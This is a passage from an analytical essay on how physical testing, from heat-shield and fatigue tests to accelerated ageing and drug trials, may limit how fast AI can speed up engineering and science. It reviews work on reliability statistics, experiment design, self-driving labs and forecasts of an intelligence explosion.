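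In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let an assessor with vague beliefs state only what she has good evidence for, then calculate the worst result consistent with it. Suppose she is 90% sure that a program fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 uses, and states nothing else. Before any tests, the worst-case chance that the program gets through the next 1,000 uses without failing is 81%. After 10,000 tests without a failure, their formula gives 90%. More such tests can never raise it above 90.5%, because her stated belief allows a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000.

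All these calculations also assume that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if trials may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, more clean runs can make a cautious assessor less confident. A long clean run could also occur because every test repeated the same easy conditions. Someone who naively counted NASA's first roughly 1,620 arc-jet tests as independent, clean trials of Orion's flight would have put the chance of trouble below 0.2%.

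### Choosing the next test

When a designer has two rival explanations, it can calculate which test would best tell them apart. Imagine that one model attributes cracks in a heat shield to a weak batch of material, and another to trapped gas. The designer considers them equally likely. These invented figures show how often each model predicts a crack:

| Test | Weak batch | Trapped gas |
|---|---|---|
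| Intense heat | 10% | 10% |
| Medium heat | 40% | 60% |
| Gentle heat | 10% | 90% |

The test at intense heat can't distinguish between the two models, because both predict the same result. At gentle heat, a crack makes trapped gas nine times as likely as a weak batch, and the absence of a crack does the reverse. At medium heat, one result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so the designer would need about 25 tests on average to become as sure as one test at gentle heat would make them.

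For a larger set of models, the designer can measure its uncertainty as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability it gives to model i. It then works out how much each possible result would reduce H, averages over the results, and divides by the time or cost of the test. With two equally likely models, H starts at 1 bit. The gentle test removes 0.53 bits on average and the medium one 0.03.

This method gives no value to a test on which all the models agree, so it can miss an effect that they all leave out, such as air drag, which both pendulum formulas omit. A sensible designer would therefore also reserve some tests for the conditions in which people will use the machine, even when every model predicts that nothing will happen.

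### How much has AI saved so far?

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. In 2025, Keith Brown's group at Boston University reviewed published comparisons and found that such programs typically reached a given result with about a sixth of the experiments that a reference method needed. The reduction varied widely and tended to be larger when there were more ingredients or settings to adjust. The reference method was often random choice, which a good chemist wouldn't use, so the reduction compared with an expert is probably smaller.

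Protein design has improved much more. Researchers often want a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target such as part of a virus. With older methods, usually fewer than one design in 100 worked, so laboratories tested thousands for each target. BindCraft, a design program published in 2025, had an average success rate of 46% across 12 targets, ranging from 10% to 100%. The company Chai Discovery reported the same year that 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound to their targets, compared with less than 0.1% for earlier computational methods.

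To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory would have to test about 3,000 designs if 0.1% of designs succeed, 18 if 16% do, and five if 46% do. These numbers assume that successes are spread evenly across targets, but some targets are harder than others. Chai Discovery tested up to 20 designs on each of 52 targets. If every design had had a 16% chance of success, about 97% of the targets would have had at least one binder, but only half did. Similarly, some inputs cause many separately written programs to fail. For the harder targets, testing a few more designs of the same kind may not help.

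AI can also make use of a fast laboratory instead of reducing the number of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 chose mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds, and the protein cost 40% less than in the best earlier published result. That figure doesn't separate GPT-5's contribution from what any decent search program could have found with as many reactions.

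In all these cases, the laboratory was looking for something that worked and could identify it with a quick measurement. A protein that binds to its target in a dish may still be useless or harmful as a medicine. The large savings in finding candidates are therefore weak evidence about how much testing an approved drug or a certified engine would need.

### Hours, weeks and years

A binding test takes hours, and a robot can run hundreds at once. Firing a rocket engine takes minutes at most, but the campaign with 26 firings averaged only about one every two days, because engineers have to inspect the engine, study the data and prepare the stand between firings. AI could speed up the analysis, and more stands and engines would allow firings in parallel.

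Fatigue tests load a part over and over until it cracks, and how long they took used to depend mainly on the speed of the machine. At 50 cycles a second, a billion cycles take about 230 days. Ultrasonic machines that run at 20,000 cycles a second need about 14 hours. But such rapid loading can heat the metal, and it leaves far less time for corrosion, so the result may not apply to a part that spends 20 years in sea air. A whole aircraft is also difficult to shake that fast, and tests of complete airframes usually take years.

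Testing extra copies of a machine at the same time shortens a test only for some kinds of failure. If a machine is equally likely to fail in any hour of its life, 1,000 machines running for an hour provide as much evidence as one machine running for 1,000 hours. Butler and Finelli make this assumption when they calculate how copies shorten a test. The assumption doesn't hold for anything that wears out. Testing a thousand new batteries for a day provides almost no evidence about their tenth year. A drug trial with more patients can measure five-year survival more precisely, but it still takes five years.

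### Speeding up ageing

Engineers often avoid the wait by making a product age faster. Many chemical reactions speed up with temperature according to the same exponential rule as the reaction rates discussed earlier. If one reaction with an energy barrier B causes the ageing, a hot test speeds it up by a factor of

e^[(B/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ is the normal temperature, T₂ is the test temperature, both in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant. For a barrier of 0.7 eV, a plastic seal that normally sits at 40°C ages about 65 times faster at 100°C. Eight weeks in an oven then stand for ten years of use.

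The answer is very sensitive to B. If the barrier is really 0.5 eV, the test is only about 20 times faster than normal ageing, so the eight weeks represent about three years of it. Engineers can estimate B by testing at several temperatures, but the coolest tests, which are closest to normal use, take the longest.

Heat can also change which reaction matters. Suppose that in the oven, 95% of the damage comes from a reaction with a barrier of 0.7 eV and 5% from another with a barrier of 0.3 eV. An engineer might reasonably ignore the smaller one. But cooling to 40°C slows the main reaction by a factor of 65 and the other by a factor of only six, so the neglected reaction then does more than a third of the damage. A seal predicted to last ten years from the main reaction alone would last less than seven. The oven test is an extrapolation, and it fails for much the same reason as the over-heated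 arc-jet tests.

A more capable designer could reduce this risk without waiting ten years. It could check whether the same chemical changes had occurred in seals from the oven and seals from ordinary use. It could also use more sensitive instruments. If a material loses 1% of its strength a year and fails after losing 20%, an instrument accurate to 0.01% could detect the loss within a week. Extending that trend for 20 years assumes that the loss stays steady, but some materials hold up for years and then suddenly crack. To detect this early, the manufacturer can keep some of the first seals under slightly harsher conditions than any customer's and inspect them regularly, since those seals would probably crack first.

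## What does the engineering record imply for the speed of AI-driven progress?

A seal that cracks only after years, or a test stand that allows only one firing every two days, sets a minimum time for one step of a project. How much this slows the whole project depends on how long the other steps take.

### A ten-year programme

Suppose a team needs ten years to develop a new machine. Design takes six years, and tests take four because each one depends on the results of the last. With an AI that designs instantly, the programme would take four years, so it would be 2.5 times faster. If the AI also halved the testing time, the programme would be 5 times faster, and if it cut the testing time to a tenth, 25 times faster. In general,

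speed-up = 10 / (6/s + 4r)

where s is how many times faster the AI designs than people do, and r is the fraction of the testing time that remains.

| Testing time | Speed-up if design is 10 times faster | Speed-up if design is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 3.8 | 5 |
| 5 months | 10 | 25 |

If testing takes four years, it hardly matters whether AI designs ten times faster than people or infinitely faster. Forecasters who agree on how intelligent AI will become can therefore differ tenfold on the speed of progress only because they disagree about testing.

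Duraisamy applies this relationship, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, to whole fields. He guesses that AI can address about 90% of what slows down pure mathematics but only about 30% of what slows down commercial aviation. AI could then speed up progress by a factor of up to 10 in mathematics and 1.4 in aviation. He calls the analysis simplistic because the proportions could change once AI becomes capable enough.

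A designer can sometimes start a test before the previous one has finished. Suppose the four years consist of four year-long tests, each with two possible results. The designer could prepare a version of each test for every combination of earlier results and run them all at once. That takes one version of the first test, two of the second, four of the third and eight of the fourth, or 15 tests in one year instead of four in four years. With ten possible results per test, it would take 1,111 tests. If a test gave a result that the designer hadn't listed, the prepared versions of later tests might all be useless.

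### Three feedback loops

Forecasts of very rapid progress usually assume that AI will help to build better AI. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates three ways this could happen. AI could write better AI software, such as training methods; it could design better chips; or AI and robots could build more chips. For each feedback loop, the paper estimates how far progress could go before reaching physical limits. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts an improvement in software or chips as if it were extra computing power.

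| Loop | Possible gain in effective compute | Main physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | about 10 trillion times | almost none |
| Chip technology | about 200 times with the present kind of chip, perhaps a few million times with new kinds | trial chips, new materials and manufacturing steps |
| Chip production | about 300,000 times, using sunlight that reaches the Earth | new factories, robots and power equipment |

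The estimates are rough, and a high limit doesn't mean anyone will reach it quickly. In the chip technology loop, AI could remove many design errors on a computer, but somebody would still have to make and measure a smaller transistor or a new kind of stack. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from human level to superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect such work to slow self-improvement, because nobody can speed up manufacturing without limit.

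Chip production would probably accelerate last. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, the research group that also published the estimates in the table, examines how fast robots could build more robots if AI did all the thinking. One of its methods starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced goods worth about half as much as its physical capital. At that rate the sector could reproduce itself in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one.

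Such growth would also make testing easier. After ten doublings there could be a thousand times as many laboratories and test stands, and Forethought expects some technologies to speed up only once this expansion has begun. But the estimate depends on the new factories working more or less as planned, and more test stands wouldn't shorten a test that has to last ten years.

### Experiments that run on a computer

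The software loop, in which AI improves AI software, needs no factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this could make AI improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers would still have to run experiments, training models and measuring how well they do, because they usually can't predict from theory whether a new training method will work. Forethought sees two main obstacles. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months.

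Unlike engineering simulations, these experiments can't leave out a physical effect, because a trained model is the real object, not a prediction of how some other object will behave. Extrapolation is still a danger, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

A co-author of that report wrote a follow-up, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which uses a formula from economics. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the computing power available for experiments, both equal to 1 today. The speed of progress is then

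Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ describes how well labour and computing power can replace each other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, then even unlimited labour can't raise the speed above

2^(−1/ρ)

One estimate for American manufacturing puts ρ at −0.4. With that value, AI software could never improve more than about 6 times as fast as it does today, no matter how many AI researchers worked on it or how clever they were. The limit is 32 times today's rate if ρ is −0.2, and about 100 times if it is −0.15. If ρ is zero, there is no limit.

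The follow-up's author thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible. Economists estimated ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and where firms had more workers, not smarter ones. More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips. A commenter adds that the formula also implies that extra computing power alone couldn't have achieved much. Yet the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, and hardly anyone would say that most of that growth was useless. This is a good reason to distrust the formula over such a wide range, but it doesn't show where the real ceiling lies. The author puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%.

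More recent evidence hasn't settled the matter. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. AI already does much of the work in AI research. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. Experiments per researcher had also reached a record, though extra computing power may explain part of that.

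### How far can thinking replace tests?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the story about the flickering stars, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, with Nate Soares in 2025. On the book's website, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* concedes that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. It compares this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

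Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a clever shopper would also try to shorten the remaining hour. Similarly, an AI might find the answer in old data or think of a faster test. It could run many less reliable tests in parallel, combine several questions in one complicated experiment and separate the results, or build better equipment. For example, instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one at a time, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all. Sometimes it could skip the test and build a machine that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

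They offer the Human Genome Project as a precedent. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, but it finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods and equipment. The project was only about 15% faster than planned overall, though the pace at the end suggests that a second genome would have taken far less time. Reading DNA is also unusually easy to speed up, more so than a fatigue test or a drug trial, because it means repeating the same short measurement a huge number of times.

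Yudkowsky and Soares's other main example is general relativity, which astronomers first tested on new data in 1919, several years after Einstein proposed it. They argue that careful thinkers had no need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. This is a fair example of inferable knowledge, but the inference depended on decades of astronomers' measurements of the orbit. As titotal argued about the falling apples, thought cannot recover an effect that the data don't contain.

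GPS engineers designed the satellites so that their clocks could run with or without Einstein's relativistic correction. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as an easy way to handle uncertainty. It worked because the engineers knew the only two possibilities they had to prepare for.

In his 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala is also fairly optimistic about learning without new experiments. He accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. In one forecasting tournament, the best forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead, probably without considering vastly more factors. He points out that a chess expert can't plan a whole game from the first move but still beats a novice by responding better as the game develops.

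Sotala thinks an AI could learn a great deal by predicting what existing records contain and then checking its predictions. He writes that physics would probably need new experiments, but that an AI might gain enough power from fields that don't, such as mathematics and software security. AI has since advanced fastest in fields that include these two, so his guess about which fields would come first was good. His argument is less relevant to someone who wants a better engine, because that person can't switch to an easier field.

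### What thinking can't supply

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He still expects the returns to intelligence to diminish. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online summary of his argument, lists five reasons: experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has, some systems are too complex to predict, people may resist or may have to stay involved, and the laws of physics are fixed. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but less than many people imagine, for much the same reasons.

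Amodei treats experiments as a bottleneck, but he still guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The two views are therefore compatible. He and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about how much of the delay from experiments a very capable mind could remove.

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that a shortage of experiments and trustworthy evidence would limit science if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly everything done on a computer. He considers the objection that capable agents should also get better at choosing experiments and checking results. He replies that reasoning can't reveal some things, because "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model."

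This reply is correct but doesn't settle how many of the measurements nobody has made matter. DeBardeleben also worries that an efficient programme could spend all its laboratory time refining one mistaken view, because every project on its list might rest on the same wrong assumption. He wants laboratories to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn what everyone believes. A lower-heat test of Avcoat before Artemis I would have been such an experiment.

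Slow tests also make intelligence more valuable. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that if tests were fast and cheap, anyone could try thousands of options until something worked, and intelligence would hardly help. It concludes that experiments would hold back even a superintelligence. But the same reasoning implies that a superintelligence would have its greatest advantage over human engineers where each test is expensive, as with spacecraft, because it would waste fewer tests.

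Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles to superintelligence, from a shortage of training data to deliberate regulation, and say that nobody yet knows how serious any of them will be. Physical experiment comes up only as part of one of these, the "abstraction barrier", which is the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts can't easily form new ones. If that is right, an AI would have to check new concepts against the physical world, and its intelligence might grow no faster than experimental science.

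Genewein and colleagues are less worried that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping chips improving steadily takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could start running 18 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks. Genewein and colleagues note, however, that this adds only more thinking, and that the new researchers would still have to run experiments.

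Duraisamy expects AI to take over tasks where success is clear and easy to check, such as chess. He is also concerned that in turbulence, his own field, the goal is so unclear that people can't always agree on what would count as progress. This objection seems stronger for science than for engineering. The goal of a heat shield is clear, but nobody finds out until late whether the design has met it.

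Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main limits on the speed of AI-driven progress lie outside the laboratory. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a long chain of steps separates a more capable AI from any effect on society, and that this would hold even if AI improved itself. In *AI Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that AI can't learn much more from the internet and must now learn by doing. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the idea of strict speed limits and the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly.

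This argument is strongest for machines whose reliability has to be shown in use. A car maker learns about one-in-a-million events mainly by having many cars on the road, so slow adoption also delays the evidence. The argument is weaker for AI research, because a company can use its own new model on the day training finishes.

### How much weight can the record bear?

Orion and the National Ignition Facility are only weak evidence that a superhuman designer would need physical tests. Suppose one person believes that such a designer would hardly ever need them, and another believes that it would need as many as people do. Both would expect human teams with human tools to be surprised now and then. If the first had given this record a 90% chance and the second 95%, seeing it should shift the odds between their views by a factor of only 1.06.

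Comparisons between weaker and stronger designers on the same task are better evidence. For example, laboratories now need to test far fewer protein designs than they used to, which supports the optimists, at least for finding candidates.

Famous failures are also a biased sample, because few people will remember successes such as NASA's accurate prediction of Orion's speed. Suppose engineers make 10,000 predictions and 1% fail badly. If investigators write up half of the failures but only one in a thousand successes, a reader would find about 50 failures and 10 successes, and might think that simulations fail five times out of six.

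Some wrong predictions go unrecorded too. Safety margins can hide them, as they would have on Artemis I if the capsule had sunk before anyone looked at its heat shield. Most spacecraft never come back for inspection, and companies seldom publish their mistakes. So the famous cases greatly exaggerate how often simulations fail badly, but they may understate how often simulations are harmlessly wrong.

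The kind of knowledge missing in these failures matters more than the number of failures. Even a complete count would be little help in predicting how well a better designer would do.

| Failure | What the designers lacked | How they could have got it |
|---|---|---|
| Orion's heat shield | the idea that gas might build up during the skip | inferable |
| Orion's heat shield | the permeability and strength of half-charred Avcoat | measurable-only |
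| Fusion shots before 2012 | the effect of the tent on the implosion | computable |
| Logic errors in chips | the conflict between circuit and specification | inferable |
| Plutonium gun, 1944 | the stray neutrons from reactor-made plutonium | measurable-only at the time |

Even a hundred failures like the logic errors would not show that physical tests are needed, because an AI could find all of them on a computer. The plutonium gun is a single case, but it shows that a simple, well-understood design can depend on a number that nobody has measured. Orion appears twice because one failure can involve several kinds of missing knowledge.

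Suppose the tests in the ten-year programme come in year-long rounds, and each round has a 75% chance of revealing a fault that forces a redesign and another round. On average there will be four rounds, which gives the four years of testing. Now suppose the AI designs instantly and also prevents some of the faults by better reasoning.

| Share of faults prevented | Average rounds | Speed-up of the programme |
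|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.5 |
| Half | 1.6 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 1.08 | 9.25 |
| All | 1 | 10 |

Preventing half of the faults already brings most of the gain. But the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 10, because even a perfect design needs one round of testing unless people are willing to trust it untested. To go faster, the designer would have to shorten the test itself. A designer that prevents 90% of faults can't skip 90% of the first tests, because it doesn't know beforehand which of its designs contain the remaining faults.

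### From software to aircraft

Mathematics and much of software involve no physical tests, and progress there has been extraordinarily fast in 2026. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and in October published 722 manuscripts of results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. He also tracks a public table with 126 entries, each the largest known network for a given limit on the links per point and the steps between any two points. By 7 October, people had replaced records 192 times that year, across 80 of the entries. Duraisamy's guess of a tenfold speed-up in mathematics now looks cautious. Amdahl's law would predict a large speed-up where a computer can do both the work and the checking.

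Chips come next, since so many of their faults are errors of logic. A company that now needs three manufacturing runs of four months each could save eight months by getting the circuit right the first time, but it would still wait four months for the chip. A new manufacturing process would be harder to speed up than a new circuit, because engineers have to make and measure many trial wafers before they know what the process can do.

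DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The programme has the resources to make six, and the testing instrument is available for only two. More intelligent agents could consider a million compositions and choose the final two better, but the instrument could still test only two. Robotic laboratories help where samples and measurements are easy to standardize, but much less where the work needs a rare instrument or years of exposure.

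Medicine as a whole can speed up even if each treatment still takes years to develop. Duraisamy expects AI to design promising drugs in hours, while synthesis and trials in animals and people still take years. But if ten times as many good drugs enter trials at once, ten times as many can come out at the end. Something like Amodei's tenfold acceleration could then happen without faster trials, provided there are enough patients, doctors and money. This speedup would not happen where each treatment builds on the results of the last trial.

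Progress would probably speed up least for large machines. An airliner needs prototypes, thousands of hours of tests, approval from regulators, new production lines and retrained pilots, which is why Duraisamy's estimate for aviation is only 1.4. Builders make few copies of such machines, so each test is expensive, and they can rarely afford to destroy one to see how it fails. But the estimate assumes that AI can do little about the other 70%, and robots that build prototypes and test stands could change that. An AI designer in a hurry would also have good reason to choose small machines over airliners, because it could build and break thousands of them.
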